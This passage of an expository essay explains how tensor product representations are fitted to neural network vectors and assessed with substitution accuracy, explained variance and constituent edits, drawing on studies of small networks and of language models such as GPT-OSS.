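$$26 \times 20 + 21 \times 20 + 400 \times 64 + 64 = 26{,}604 .$$

These values have to reproduce 50,000 training vectors (3.2 million numbers) and then generalise to new lists. There are over 300 million possible lists of six letters, so memorising the training lists would help little on the test.

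Although $W$ holds 96% of the adjustable values, it applies the same operation to every list, so it can rearrange the information in the sum but can't add information about a particular list. It is still essential. In 2018, McCoy and colleagues fitted the model to a network that reverses lists, with and without $W$, trying twelve ways of splitting the network's 60 numbers into a filler dimension and a role dimension. Substitution accuracy never rose above 0.1% without $W$, but reached 99% with $W$, ten filler dimensions and six role dimensions. The network's vectors had the structure of a TPR, but their coordinates did not match those of a plain TPR.

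Related experiments supported the rule that exact unbinding needs at least as many role dimensions as roles. For strings of up to six digits, which have six right-to-left roles, accuracy rose with each added role dimension up to six and then levelled off.

### How a fit can fail

A neural network can in principle approximate almost any function from lists to vectors. A TPR with a given role scheme can only add up one contribution for each role-filler pair. McCoy and colleagues argue that success is meaningful because of this restriction. An invented case shows how a perfectly usable encoding can violate it. Suppose that a network encodes each two-letter string of As and Bs as a single number:

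| String | Additive code | Shuffled code | Best TPR fit to the shuffled code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| AB | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| BA | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| BB | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |

Both codes give every string its own number, so a decoder could learn to read either. In the additive code, changing the first letter from A to B always adds 2, and changing the second letter from A to B always adds 1. A TPR with left-to-right roles fits this exactly. In the shuffled code, changing the second letter from A to B adds 1 after an A but subtracts 1 after a B. These effects average to zero, so the best-fitting TPR gives the second letter no effect. It represents both AA and AB as 0.5, which is equally close to their two codes. A decoder that picks the nearest code has to guess between them, so it would get about half the strings right.

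A network trained only to produce the right output could settle on either kind of code, so a good fit is informative about the network as long as the role scheme could have failed to fit. For two-letter strings, wickelroles would fit even the shuffled code perfectly, because a letter and its neighbours identify the whole string. Every string then has its own role-filler pairs, and the TPR becomes a lookup table. For lists of up to six letters drawn from 26, neither 21 roles nor 729 are nearly enough for this to happen.

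### Substitution accuracy and explained variance

Explained variance, written $R^2$, is the usual way to score a fit without involving a decoder:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_S \lVert E(S)-\hat{E}(S)\rVert^2}{\sum_S \lVert E(S)-\bar{E}\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{E}$ is the average of the real vectors. A perfect fit scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. For the shuffled code above, the squared errors add up to 1 and the squared distances from the average add up to 5, so $R^2$ is 0.8. That looks respectable for a fit that has lost one of the two letters.

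$R^2$ weights all variation equally, whether or not the network uses it. A small difference between vectors may determine which letter comes first, even if much larger differences have no effect on the output. A fit can therefore miss information the decoder uses despite a high $R^2$, or capture all of it with a modest $R^2$.

Zhang and McCoy report both measures for a set of small networks. They trained three kinds of recurrent network, including GRUs, to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers drawn from a vocabulary of 20. All the networks reached perfect accuracy. Across the six combinations of network and task, the fitted TPRs had an average substitution accuracy of 99.97% and an average $R^2$ of 0.9385. The fit therefore misses about 6% of the variation in the vectors, but the decoders almost always gave the right answer without it. These averages don't show whether the leftover variation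 is a harmless by-product of the computation or follows a pattern that a TPR does not capture.

Substitution accuracy also has limitations. It doesn't measure how well the fitted vectors preserve information that the chosen decoder ignores, although another part of a larger network might use that information. It also counts correct answers, whether or not they match the original network's answers. When McCoy and colleagues trained simple feed-forward networks to put letters into alphabetical order, the networks got 97.3% of the lists right on average, but their decoders got 97.9% right with the best-fitting TPRs. A fitted vector that corrects a mistake counts as a success, even though it fails to reproduce the network's output.

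Sentence-embedding models also have no decoder and produce only a vector, so $R^2$ is the natural measure for them. Zhang and McCoy obtained values above 0.90 for three recent models, using short sentences with a fixed subject-verb-object pattern. Subject, verb and object therefore account for most of the variation among the embeddings of such sentences, but the remainder may still matter for later tasks.

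### Twelve combinations of network and task

McCoy and colleagues trained ten copies of the reversing GRU from different random starting weights, and all ten reversed every test list correctly. With bidirectional roles, substitution accuracy never fell below 99.98%, or one error in 5,000 test lists. Right-to-left roles did nearly as well, while left-to-right and bag-of-words roles did poorly. This fits the task because the decoder has to begin with the last letter, which has the same right-to-left role in a list of any length. Its left-to-right role depends on the list's length.

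The wider study covered three tasks: copying a list, reversing it, and interleaving it. Interleaving takes letters alternately from the start and the end, so Q M Z V R becomes Q R M V Z. McCoy and colleagues trained a GRU, a standard transformer, a bottleneck transformer and a multi-layer perceptron (a feed-forward network that takes in the whole list at once) on each task. With ten runs of each combination of task and network, and five role schemes for each run, they made 600 fits.

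Bidirectional roles worked well in all twelve combinations, averaging more than 0.99 in eleven and 0.973 in the bottleneck transformer that reversed lists. Bag-of-words roles failed in all twelve. Of the one-directional schemes, left-to-right roles mostly did better for copying and right-to-left roles for reversing, but neither was adequate for most of the interleaving networks.

The 2018 study had found the same pattern in recurrent networks that processed strings of digits. These are its average substitution accuracies, in per cent, over five runs:

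| Task | Left-to-right | Right-to-left | Bidirectional | Wickelroles | Bag-of-words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 87 | 11 | 99 | 28 | 0 |
| Reverse | 6 | 99 | 100 | 18 | 0 |
| Interleave | 27 | 18 | 99 | 63 | 0 |
| Sort | 90 | 90 | 92 | 88 | 89 |

The four network designs in the newer study do not provide equally strong evidence. The multi-layer perceptron is the least surprising success. Its input is a row of letter vectors with one slot per position, which is already a TPR with left-to-right roles, like the input to NETtalk. The layers between this input and the vector under study are linear except for a final step that sets negative numbers to zero, so only that step could have destroyed the structure. The standard transformer is also an easy case, because McCoy and colleagues fitted each of its vectors with only one role-filler pair. The GRU and the bottleneck transformer are harder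 tests, because both send the letters through many nonlinear steps and still produce a single vector that is close to a plain sum over letters and positions.

### Do extra parameters explain the fit?

The number of adjustable values does not explain these results. A scheme with more roles has more adjustable values, which usually improves the fit. Wickelroles have 729 roles and a total of 40,764 values in the setup above, compared with 26,604 for bidirectional roles, yet they did worse in all twelve combinations.

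Wickelroles cannot distinguish A A B A A A from A A A B A A, because both lists contain the same letters with the same neighbours. This limitation probably explains little of the gap, however, because such lists are rare in random data and Wickelroles fitted the reversing bottleneck transformer fairly well.

The two one-directional schemes offer a cleaner comparison because both have six roles and the same number of parameters, and both can represent any list without ambiguity. In 2018, left-to-right roles scored 87% on the copying networks and right-to-left roles scored 11%, while on the reversing networks they scored 6% and 99%. The number of parameters therefore cannot explain why the better scheme changed between the two tasks.

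In 2018, McCoy and colleagues also varied the size of the model while keeping the roles the same. For a reversing network, they increased the filler and role vectors from 20 numbers to 60, which raised the number of adjustable values from about 24,000 to 217,000. Accuracy with bidirectional roles stayed at 99.6%. They then replaced the tensor product with simpler ways of binding. Multiplying the matching entries of 60-number filler and role vectors reached 99.3% with only about 4,600 adjustable values, but the same operation reached only 38.6% with 20-number vectors. Circular convolution, the binding operation in holographic reduced representations, reached 96.4% with 60-number vectors and right-to-left roles but only 6.6% with bidirectional roles.

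A good fit thus does not depend on a large model, but DISCOVER could still be fitting something like a table with a separate vector for each role-filler pair. Bidirectional roles for 26 letters allow 546 pairs, so a table of 64-number vectors would need 34,944 values, not many more than the TPR. To test this possibility, McCoy and colleagues built an encoder that gives every pair its own random vector and adds the vectors up, so the vector for A in first position is unrelated to the vector for A in second position. DISCOVER still fitted this encoder well on pairs it had seen during fitting. High substitution accuracy therefore supports the claim that a vector is a sum of contributions from role-filler pairs, but showing that the contributions are built from reusable parts requires a test on withheld pairs.

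### Networks that do not need order

Bag-of-words roles did much better on the networks that sort their input. In 2018 they reached 89%, within three points of the best scheme.

For the newer sorting networks, McCoy and colleagues added a scheme designed for the task. Each letter's role is its place in alphabetical order, so C has the role "first" in Q M Z C. This scheme gave the best fit for the multi-layer perceptron (97.9%) and the standard transformer (87.1%). Wickelroles gave the best fit for the GRU (93.5%) and the bottleneck transformer (97.9%).

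These fits are less impressive than those for copying and reversing. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the sorting networks may follow TPR structure only roughly, or that they may combine several kinds of role, such as alphabetical rank and neighbouring letters. In the two networks where Wickelroles fit best, the scheme may also have done so simply because it has by far the most adjustable values. The comparisons that rule out an effect of model size come from tasks in which order matters, so they may not apply to sorting.

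### What the 2018 study found about network design

McCoy and colleagues credit Monner and Reggia (2012) with the first search for learned role-filler structure inside a network, but that analysis relied on detailed reasoning about one network design. McCoy and colleagues' 2018 method needed only a network's vectors, so the same test could be used to compare different designs.

The researchers expected a network's roles to match its architecture. They paired each of three kinds of encoder with each of three kinds of decoder. The kinds were unidirectional, bidirectional and tree-based, with the last following a tree supplied with the digits. For the copying task, the decoder largely determined the roles. With a unidirectional encoder and a tree-based decoder, tree roles reached 88% and no other scheme exceeded 11%. With a tree-based encoder and a unidirectional decoder, bidirectional roles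 led with 87% and tree roles fell to 53%. This makes sense if training shapes the encoder's vector to suit the decoder. The pattern was weaker for reversing, where tree roles reached only 41% with the unidirectional encoder and tree-based decoder.

The method failed on copying and reversing when the decoder was bidirectional. The network that copied only 83% of strings correctly had such a decoder, but poor learning can't fully explain the failure. A network with the same kind of decoder and a one-directional encoder copied 95% of strings correctly, yet the best of the six role schemes still reached only 40%. A network can evidently store a string well enough to reproduce it even when none of the obvious TPRs describes how the string is stored.

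### Four sentence encoders with weak structure

In the same study, McCoy and colleagues analysed four sentence-embedding systems. InferSent and SPINN had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, Skip-thought to predict neighbouring sentences, and the fourth to rate film reviews. SPINN and the review model combine words along a parse tree. Learning filler vectors from scratch worked poorly for such a large vocabulary, so the researchers used each system's existing word vectors and learned only a linear adjustment to them.

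These systems have no decoder that writes the sentence out again. The researchers therefore trained classifiers on the real embeddings, froze them, and measured how often they gave the same answer for the fitted embedding. For sentiment, paraphrase and similarity judgements, structured roles had no marked advantage over bag-of-words. Judging whether one sentence follows from another did reveal some differences:

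| System | Agreement with bag-of-words roles | Agreement with tree roles |
|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 71% | 77% |
| Skip-thought | 37% | 36% |
| Review model | 49% | 67% |
| SPINN | 58% | 76% |

Tree roles clearly helped for the two tree-based systems. Every scheme fitted Skip-thought badly, with accuracy close to the one in three expected from guessing among the three possible answers. Even the better fits lost a good deal of accuracy. InferSent answered 84% of these questions correctly with its real embeddings, but only 72% with the best TPR and 66% with bag-of-words.

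To check their conclusion that structure in these embeddings was weak, McCoy and colleagues also tested analogies between sentences. For example, subtracting *I see* from *I see now* should give the same vector as subtracting *you know* from *you know now* if a system uses left-to-right roles, but not if it uses right-to-left roles. Analogies suited to bidirectional roles held best in all four systems, which suggests some sensitivity to order. However, these analogies are the least demanding, because any analogy that follows from bidirectional roles also follows from left-to-right, right-to-left and bag-of-words roles. Their success therefore does little to show which scheme a system uses.

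Like Soulos and colleagues after them, the researchers suspected that the training tasks had not required much structure.

### What later work changed

The 2026 version of the method adds the constant vector $b$ to the 2018 formula. Its test is somewhat harder because the decoders have to mark the end of the list themselves, whereas in 2018 the researchers told the decoder when to stop. The newer study also extends the results from recurrent networks to feed-forward networks and transformers.

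The larger change is in the results on language. In 2018, structure was hard to find in the systems trained on real sentences. McCoy and colleagues now report that structured roles fit the vectors of large language models far better than bag-of-words does, so the earlier result looks specific to those four encoders and their training rather than true of networks that process language in general. But none of the newer study's four designs has a bidirectional decoder, so the method's 2018 failure on networks with such decoders remains unexplained.

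## What the method finds in large language models

McCoy and colleagues applied DISCOVER to seven models with public weights (Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Llama-3.1-8b, OLMo-2-13B, Pythia-12b and Qwen3-14b) to find out whether modern language models have the structure that the sentence encoders of 2018 seemed to lack. They first fitted a linearly transformed TPR to the vector at the full stop, which contains much of the preceding text, at five depths from the first layer after the input embeddings to the last. They then gave the fitted vectors to decoders that had been trained only on real vectors to write out the text. These decoders could recover the words from a fitted vector only if it resembled the real one in the respects that matter for that task.

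### Word order at the full stop

For lists of three to five nouns, bidirectional roles gave about the same accuracy as the real vectors. Predecessor roles did much worse, even though there are far more of them. The models therefore seem to store a list by each word's position rather than by which word comes before it. For simple sentences such as *The spy helped the poet*, the roles subject, verb and object gave perfect accuracy, but in these sentences a word's grammatical role always matches its position.

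The complex sentences can separate a word's position from its grammatical role. They follow six basic patterns, with optional adjectives and relative clauses (such as *who the sailor hired*) that shift the main nouns and verbs to different positions. Bidirectional roles fit closely throughout and did substantially better than syntactic roles. At the full stop, then, a word's contribution depends more on its position in the sentence than on its grammatical role.

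This surprised McCoy and colleagues, because earlier studies had found a good deal of syntax in language models. They suspected that a decoder trained to write the words in order might rely on positions and ignore grammatical information that is also present. They trained new decoders to write out a parse of the sentence, either as nested brackets around its phrases or as a labelled list of which word depends on which. They gave these decoders the same fitted vectors as before, and bidirectional roles still performed best. They conclude that the full stop mainly stores the sequence of words, and that the new decoders probably learned to work out the grammar from that sequence.

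That is a reasonable conclusion for these sentences. With only six patterns and 200,000 training examples, a decoder can easily learn to parse from word order. The experiment doesn't show how the full stop's vector would represent a sentence such as *The captain saw the spy with the telescope*, whose word order allows two structures. McCoy and colleagues also tried only one syntactic scheme, based on their own parsing rules, and a different one might have fitted better. The word vectors could contain more grammatical information than the full stop's vector, which would reconcile this result with the earlier studies.

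### Replacing the whole input to GPT-OSS

The token-by-token analysis of GPT-OSS-20b needs no separate decoder, because the model itself reads the fitted vectors. McCoy and colleagues chose six tasks for it:

- **Arithmetic:** working out expressions such as 7 + −6 × 3, where the multiplication has to come first.
- **Syllogisms:** reading two premises, such as *No polite agents are painters* and *All gamblers are painters*, and returning the first of four listed conclusions that follows from them.
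- **Code execution:** predicting the result of a call to one of two short Python functions, applied to one of two lists of letters.
- **Sentence transformations:** turning an active sentence into a passive one, a past-tense sentence into the present tense, or a statement into a yes/no question. These are three separate tasks.

Each prompt begins with instructions and worked examples that are the same throughout a task. McCoy and colleagues did not change the vectors for this text. They replaced the vector of every prompt token from the first one that varies onward, at each of GPT-OSS's 25 layers.

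They compared five role schemes, which differ in what they put into each vector. This is what each scheme puts into the vector for *helped* in *The spy helped the poet*:

| Role scheme | Contents of the vector for *helped* |
|---|---|
| Bag-of-words | *The*, *spy* and *helped*, all with the same role |
| Bidirectional, own token only | *helped* in (2, 0) |
| Bidirectional, all tokens so far | *The* in (0, 2), *spy* in (1, 1), *helped* in (2, 0) |
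| Task-specific, own token only | *helped* as the verb |
| Task-specific, all tokens so far (pair roles) | *The*, *spy* and *helped*, each with its own grammatical position plus "as encoded at the verb" |

Pair roles gave the best fit on all six tasks. The largest gap between GPT-OSS's own accuracy and its average accuracy with the fitted vectors was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. A sum with one term per token can therefore replace nearly everything GPT-OSS computes while processing these inputs.

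Pair roles probably work best because they let a token's vector represent earlier tokens as well as that token, and because they describe positions in terms of the task. McCoy and colleagues connect them to attention, the step in which a transformer passes information between tokens. The model computes a query vector from the later token and a key vector from the earlier one, and the match between the two vectors determines how much information passes. A pair role likewise combines a description of the earlier token with a description of the later one.

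However, pair roles usually have the advantage of outnumbering bidirectional roles. The code task has 3,771 pair roles and 1,329 bidirectional roles, and syllogisms are the only task with fewer pair roles (1,772 against 1,956). This advantage doesn't fully explain the results, because in the code task the own-token scheme with task-specific roles has only 99 roles but did slightly better than bidirectional roles for all tokens so far. The comparison is least certain for the three sentence tasks, where pair roles beat bidirectional roles only narrowly. For two of those tasks, editing experiments provide further evidence that GPT-OSS's vectors reflect sentence structure.

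The task-specific roles can also be elaborate. In arithmetic, a number's role records whether the number is negative and which operators have appeared so far, because the operators affect the order of the calculation. A 3 can therefore contribute differently to an expression that began with a multiplication than to one that began with an addition. The resulting formula is still additive, but only because the researchers built some of the interactions between symbols into the roles.

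### What the replacement leaves to the network

A fitted vector has one contribution for each token, so it cannot store the product of −6 and 3 as a fact about that pair. GPT-OSS must not need such intermediate results in the vectors of its input. It could compute them later, because it generates a formatting marker before the answer and processes these new tokens normally. The experiment therefore tests how GPT-OSS stores a problem and provides little evidence about how it solves one.

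The formula is also less compact than it looks. McCoy and colleagues used 100 numbers for each filler and 50 for each role, so a TPR has 5,000 entries. GPT-OSS's vectors have 2,880 entries, so the matrix $W$ for one layer contains 14.4 million numbers, and the matrices for all 25 layers contain 360 million. Each of the six tasks has its own fit, so these totals cover only one task, and the results do not show that *spy* has the same filler vector when GPT-OSS changes a verb's tense as when it forms a passive.

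### The part that the formula misses

High substitution accuracy can hide a large difference between the fitted and the real vectors, which explained variance ($R^2$) brings out. Zhang and McCoy measured it on 29,645 sentences of the form *the actor will see the chef*, built from 77 occupations and five verbs. As well as three embedding models, they analysed the final-layer vectors that three language models produce at the full stop:

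| Model | Type | $R^2$ on test sentences |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | Embedding | 0.940 |
| EmbeddingGemma | Embedding | 0.916 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Embedding | 0.900 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Language | 0.742 |
| Qwen3-8B | Language | 0.705 |
| OLMo-2-13B | Language | 0.644 |

The lowest value, for OLMo, leaves 36% of the variation unexplained. Because variation is measured in squared distances, OLMo's typical error is about 0.6 times the typical distance between a vector and the average of all the vectors, which is large for sentences with only three varying words. Zhang and McCoy suggest that the language models fit less well because their training does not require the full stop to summarise the sentence, whereas embedding models learn to produce such a summary.

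Apart from small rounding differences, a language model gives the same sentence the same vector every time. The remainder therefore also depends on the sentence, and calling it noise without further evidence would be misleading. It can't be written as a sum of separate contributions from the subject, the verb and the object, but it could, for example, depend on combinations of words. A professor who teaches a student is less surprising than a student who teaches a professor, and representing that difference can help a model predict text. The final layer also feeds directly into the prediction of the next word, so its vector may contain more information about what is likely to follow than about the sentence that has just ended.

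Zhang and McCoy also built a sparse autoencoder (SAE) directly from each fitted TPR. An SAE rewrites a vector as a combination of features, each with an adjustable strength, and these SAEs had one feature for each of the 159 possible word-role pairs. They reconstructed the language models' vectors with an $R^2$ between 0.98 and 0.99. This is an easier task than the TPR's, because an SAE receives the real vector as input and a TPR receives only the words. Even so, the result means that most of what the TPR leaves unexplained lies within the space spanned by at most 159 directions, all derived from the TPR. In GPT-OSS, this is a small part of a space with 2,880 dimensions.

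Zhang and McCoy point out that a TPR treats each word-role pair as either present or absent, while an SAE can give it any strength. The models may therefore encode the same pairs more strongly in some sentences than in others. But a set of 159 adjustable strengths can also carry information unrelated to how strongly a word is present. One could test this by adding the remainder from one sentence to the fitted vector of another and checking whether the model's next prediction changes. If it didn't, the remainder would be irrelevant to the model's output, at least for these sentences.

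### Why decoders do better with fitted vectors

At GPT-OSS's middle layer, the decoder wrote out 71% of the complex sentences correctly from the real vectors and 96% from the vectors fitted with bidirectional roles. The fitted vectors also gave higher accuracy in the other models, often by a large margin. This is odd because the decoders had trained only on real vectors, so one would expect them to do slightly worse on fitted ones.

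McCoy and colleagues infer that the language models' real vectors have an imperfect TPR structure. The decoders learn to rely on this structure because it best predicts the words, and they make mistakes where a real vector departs from it. The fitted TPR has the same structure without the imperfections.

A simpler explanation is that any fit of this kind smooths the data. Suppose one number in the vector shows whether the sentence contains the word *tall*. In four sentences with *tall* it is 1.3, 0.9, 0.4 and 1.4, and in four sentences without it is 0.1, −0.3, 0.6 and −0.4. A decoder with a threshold of 0.5 gets six of the eight right. A least-squares fit replaces each number with the average of its group, which is 1 for the sentences with *tall* and 0 for the others, and the same decoder then gets all eight right. This would happen whatever caused the spread within each group. The network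 might be representing a clean symbol imperfectly, or it might be using the same number to store other information that it uses.

Another advantage of the fitted vectors is that DISCOVER computes them from the correct words of the sentence, so they can restore a word that the real vector barely encodes. Raising whole-sentence accuracy from 71% to 96% also requires a smaller improvement per word. If errors fell independently on the words of a twelve-word sentence, those accuracies would correspond to about 97.2% and 99.7% for single words.

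Smoothing alone doesn't explain the existing results. Fits with syntactic or bag-of-words roles also smooth the vectors, but decoders did worse with them than with fits that use bidirectional roles, so the fit must also keep the right information. Any fit with access to the words and their order might still do as well as a TPR.

One control that could settle this is to train an ordinary neural network to predict the full stop's vector from the sentence, stopping when its error equals the TPR's. The errors have to match because a flexible enough network, trained for long enough, would copy the real vectors, including their imperfections, and bring the decoder back to 71%. If the decoder also reached about 96% with the ordinary network's vectors, the improvement would come from smoothing and access to the words. If it did clearly worse, there would be good reason to think that a TPR isolates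 the structure the decoder relies on.

Another useful control would use the encoder that gives each role-filler pair its own random vector. One could add noise to the encoder's output until a decoder trained on the noisy vectors got 71% of the sentences right, then replace the noisy vectors with the fitted ones. Accuracy would probably rise here too, since DISCOVER can fit this encoder even though the encoder has no reusable parts. If it did, the result at GPT-OSS's middle layer would support the claim that the representation is a sum of contributions from words in positions, but it would not show that those contributions are built from symbols.

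On the six tasks, GPT-OSS read the vectors itself, without a separate decoder. Its 76% accuracy on syllogisms left plenty of room for improvement, but using fitted vectors at every layer changed it by no more than 2.36 points. Because the cleaner vectors did not make GPT-OSS noticeably better at logic, most of its mistakes probably come from how it reasons about the premises and conclusions rather than from how it stores them. The large benefit at the full stop may apply mainly to the separate decoder.

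### How far the results extend

All of these tests used inputs from small artificial grammars, and the test items followed the same patterns as the items used for fitting. For the GPT-OSS tasks, McCoy and colleagues chose only words that the model processes as a single token. The hand-made role schemes would not carry over to ordinary text, which has longer sentences, rare words that the model splits into several tokens, and references that run across paragraphs.

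The largest of the seven models has 27 billion parameters, because the researchers needed models that would run on a single A100 graphics processor. They analysed only GPT-OSS token by token, because of the computing time involved. Zhang and McCoy's results add new models and a different measure, but the two studies share an author and a method, so they are not independent checks on each other.

McCoy and colleagues also acknowledge that every task they analysed is fully systematic, meaning that a short symbolic program could perform it perfectly. A network that does well on such a task must track the same distinctions as the program. Most natural language tasks also require judgements of likelihood and context, for which no adequate symbolic program exists. The representations might look least like TPRs on those tasks.

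### Three views of symbols in networks

Researchers have long disagreed about what a network's success on symbolic tasks implies about symbols. Implementationalists, including Fodor and Pylyshyn, hold that a network can behave like a symbol system only by building one internally. Eliminativists hold that theories of the mind don't need symbols once we understand the network. In 1988, Smolensky proposed an intermediate position, called limitivism, which holds that networks approach symbol systems in some limit but only approximate them in practice. McCoy and colleagues favour this view.

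A formula made of fillers and roles can replace GPT-OSS's vectors for an entire problem, and GPT-OSS still gets almost as many answers right. The best argument for implementationalism starts from this result. The formula's imperfect fit need not count against implementationalism. Voltages in a computer chip also stray from their ideal values, yet we still say that the chip runs its program exactly, because small deviations don't change the circuits' output. On this view, the part of a vector that the formula misses is a detail of how the network implements the symbols.

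That defence works only if the network ignores the deviations, which nobody has shown. McCoy and colleagues also note that edits to single constituents changed GPT-OSS's answers as intended about 90% of the time, whereas a true symbol system should respond correctly every time. An implementationalist can reply that some of the failures come from errors in the fitted vectors used for the edits rather than from GPT-OSS itself.

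Eliminativists can accept all of these measurements. An influential 2010 statement of their view calls symbolic theories "occasionally useful but often misleading", and a TPR may be useful here because the tasks suit it. The researchers chose problems with known symbolic solutions, wrote the roles themselves and kept the scheme that worked best. For simple sentences in OLMo, the formula still left more than a third of the variation unexplained. If that unexplained variation affects what the model does with ordinary text, a theory based only on fillers and roles will mispredict the model in the same cases where symbolic programs have long struggled.

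Evidence about people strengthens this case. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue that modern networks combine ideas and produce novelty about as well as people do on the same tests. These abilities were among the main reasons to think that the mind uses symbols, so finding them in networks weakens that argument. The review also reports that people depart from symbolic ideals. For instance, world knowledge interferes with judgements of logical validity in both people and language models. When people must infer and combine new rules, networks trained across many small learning tasks capture the variety of their answers better than purely symbolic models do.

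Griffiths and colleagues do not eliminate symbols, however. They use symbolic systems to describe the problem a mind has to solve, and neural networks to describe the process that solves it. They also observe that the networks learned from data, such as language and code, that symbolic systems had generated. McCoy, a co-author of that review, goes further in the 2026 preprint. He and his colleagues place symbols inside the process as well, because replacing a network's vectors with symbolic structures leaves its behaviour largely intact. This is a good reply to the claim that symbols describe only the task. It is weaker against an eliminativist who accepts that networks sometimes use such structures but doubts that they explain most of what the networks do.

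Limitivism fits the mixture of close approximation and persistent error better than either of its rivals, but almost any result short of perfection would fit it too. McCoy and colleagues do not commit to a particular limit, and list more training, larger networks, greater numerical precision and less noise among the candidates. They also suggest that the deviations may be useful, because they could let a network combine exact structure with looser statistical knowledge. If so, more training need not remove them, and a better network might move away from the symbolic ideal.

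Comparing related models could make the view easier to test. Pythia-12b, one of the seven models, belongs to a family designed for studying how language models change with size and training. Fitting the same TPR to each model in the family would show whether the unexplained part shrinks with size and training. If it does, at least one of the proposed limits would have some support. If it stays the same or grows while the models get better at predicting text, eliminativists would have the stronger explanation of the unexplained part.

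## Editing one part of a representation to test whether the network uses it

GPT-OSS still solves most problems when a formula's outputs replace its vectors, so the formula must supply nearly everything the model needs from them. This doesn't show that the model responds to the formula's separate parts, because a later stage of the network could respond to each vector as a whole. A high explained variance shows even less, because a TPR can closely fit a vector that no later stage uses.

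A more direct test is to change one part of a representation and check whether the output changes as the formula predicts. Soulos and colleagues introduced this test and called it constituent surgery. They subtract one role-filler pair from a representation the network produced, add another, and let the network continue from the result.

### How an edit works

In the earlier example, *cats* = (2, 1), *dogs* = (0, 3), subject = (1, 0) and object = (1, 1), and the matrix for *cats chase dogs* without its verb had rows (2, 0) and (4, 3). To replace *cats* with *fish* = (1, 1), subtract cats-as-subject and add fish-as-subject:

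$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\4&3\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\4&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The subject's unbinding vector, (1, −1), now returns (1, 1), which is *fish*. The object's unbinding vector, (0, 1), still returns (0, 3), which is *dogs*.

With a trained network, the analyst doesn't know the true filler and role vectors and has to take them from the fitted model:

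1. Run the network on the original input and record its real vector $E$.
2. Use the fitted model to compute the contribution of the pair to remove and of the pair to add.
3. Subtract the first contribution from $E$ and add the second.
4. Put the edited vector back into the network and compare the output with the correct output for the changed input.

For a change of filler, the edited vector is

$$E' = E - W\,\mathrm{vec}(f_{\text{old}} \otimes r) + W\,\mathrm{vec}(f_{\text{new}} \otimes r).$$

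To move an element instead of replacing it, the analyst keeps the filler vector and changes the role vector. Either edit usually changes every number in $E$ by a precise amount, because $W$ spreads each filler-role pair over all of $E$.

The edit starts from the real vector, so it keeps whatever the formula failed to capture about the original input. If $\hat{E}$ is the fitted vector, the same edit can be written as

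$$E' = \hat{E}(\text{new input}) + \bigl[E(\text{old input}) - \hat{E}(\text{old input})\bigr].$$

A successful edit therefore also shows that the unexplained remainder from the old input did not override the new content. This is only weak evidence about whether networks rely on the remainder, because the two inputs usually differ in only one or two elements and much of the old remainder may suit the new input as well.

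### Edits to small networks

Soulos and colleagues edited the recurrent network they had trained on SCAN, the task of translating commands into actions. In *jump opposite left*, for example, they subtracted *opposite* and added *around*. The output should then change from turning left twice and jumping once to repeating a left turn and a jump several times.

They also chained edits together. In one example, five successive replacements turned the vector for *run left twice after jump opposite right thrice* into the vector for *look right thrice after walk around right thrice*, and the decoder produced the correct actions after every step. They report high accuracy even for chains this long, with little variation across three runs.

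In these edits, the researchers replaced words only with others of the same grammatical category, and they never replaced *and* or *after*, because changing either one alters many of the other roles in the command. When a replacement changed another word's role, they updated that role too, using the rules they had written to describe the learned roles. The edits therefore support those rules as well as the fitted vectors.

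McCoy and colleagues tested 1,000 edits on networks that copy, reverse or interleave lists of letters. If a reversing network is given W X C, for example, replacing C with D in its vector should make it output D X W. Accuracy was near perfect on all three tasks for the multi-layer perceptron, the GRU and the bottleneck transformer. They left out the standard transformer because a single role-filler pair was enough to fit each of its vectors, so an edit would have overwritten the entire vector.

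In all seven language models, after a noun was replaced in the vector for a full stop, separate decoders read the edited vector almost as accurately as the original. Because the decoders read the vectors, rather than the language models themselves, this shows how the information is arranged there but not whether the language models use it.

### Edits inside GPT-OSS

The edits to GPT-OSS avoid this problem because the model itself produces the answer. They are also more complicated, because the pair roles that fitted GPT-OSS best imply that every token's vector contains all the tokens before it. Changing *spy* to *astronaut* in *The spy helped the poet* requires editing the vector for *spy* and every vector after it, at all 25 layers. The subject noun has a different pair role in each vector, so the edit subtracts and adds different pairs at each token.

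McCoy and colleagues tried 31 kinds of edit across the six tasks, with 100 examples of each. The average accuracy was 0.903. These are the results that they describe in most detail:

| Task | Edit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Replace a number | 0.978 |
| Arithmetic | Swap two numbers | 0.978 |
| Code | Replace a letter in a list | 0.99 |
| Code | Change how often a function repeats a list | 1.00 |
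| Code | Change which function the program calls | 0.95 |
| Code | Change which list the function receives | 0.96 |
| Code | Move a letter from one list to another | 0.950 |
| Change of tense | Move an adjective | 0.980 |
| Change of tense | Move a prepositional phrase | 0.892 |
| Change of tense | Move a relative clause | 0.958 |

In one arithmetic example, the input is −2 + 3 × −4 and the edit changes the 3 to an 8, so the answer should change from −14 to −34. In one of the sentence examples, the edit moves *polite* from object to subject, so GPT-OSS should treat *The economists stopped the polite tourists* as *The polite economists stopped the tourists*.

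The ten results in the table average 0.96. If each one is a single kind of edit, the other 21 kinds average about 0.87, so the table makes the edits look somewhat more successful than they were overall. But some failures may have nothing to do with the edit, since GPT-OSS gets about a quarter of the syllogisms wrong even without one.

Changing a filler is the easier test. One of the 25 layers is the embedding layer, where a vector contains little more than the identity of its token. Replacing *spy* with *astronaut* there is close to typing a different word, so we would expect the model's answer to change.

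Changing a role is different because GPT-OSS has no position vectors to swap. The original transformer added a vector for each position to its input, but GPT-OSS represents position by rotating the queries and keys in attention. Any positional information in its representations must therefore have developed through training. Moving a relative clause from a singular noun to a plural one is especially informative, because the clause's verb has to change from *helps* to *help* in the present-tense output. The past-tense input contains only *helped*, which is the same for singular and plural, so GPT-OSS must compute the new form from the edited structure.

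### Editing only the target token

McCoy and colleagues tested whether they also had to edit all the later tokens. They repeated the edits but changed only the vectors of the word being replaced or moved. Replacing a filler still worked almost as well, but accuracy dropped substantially when the edit changed a role.

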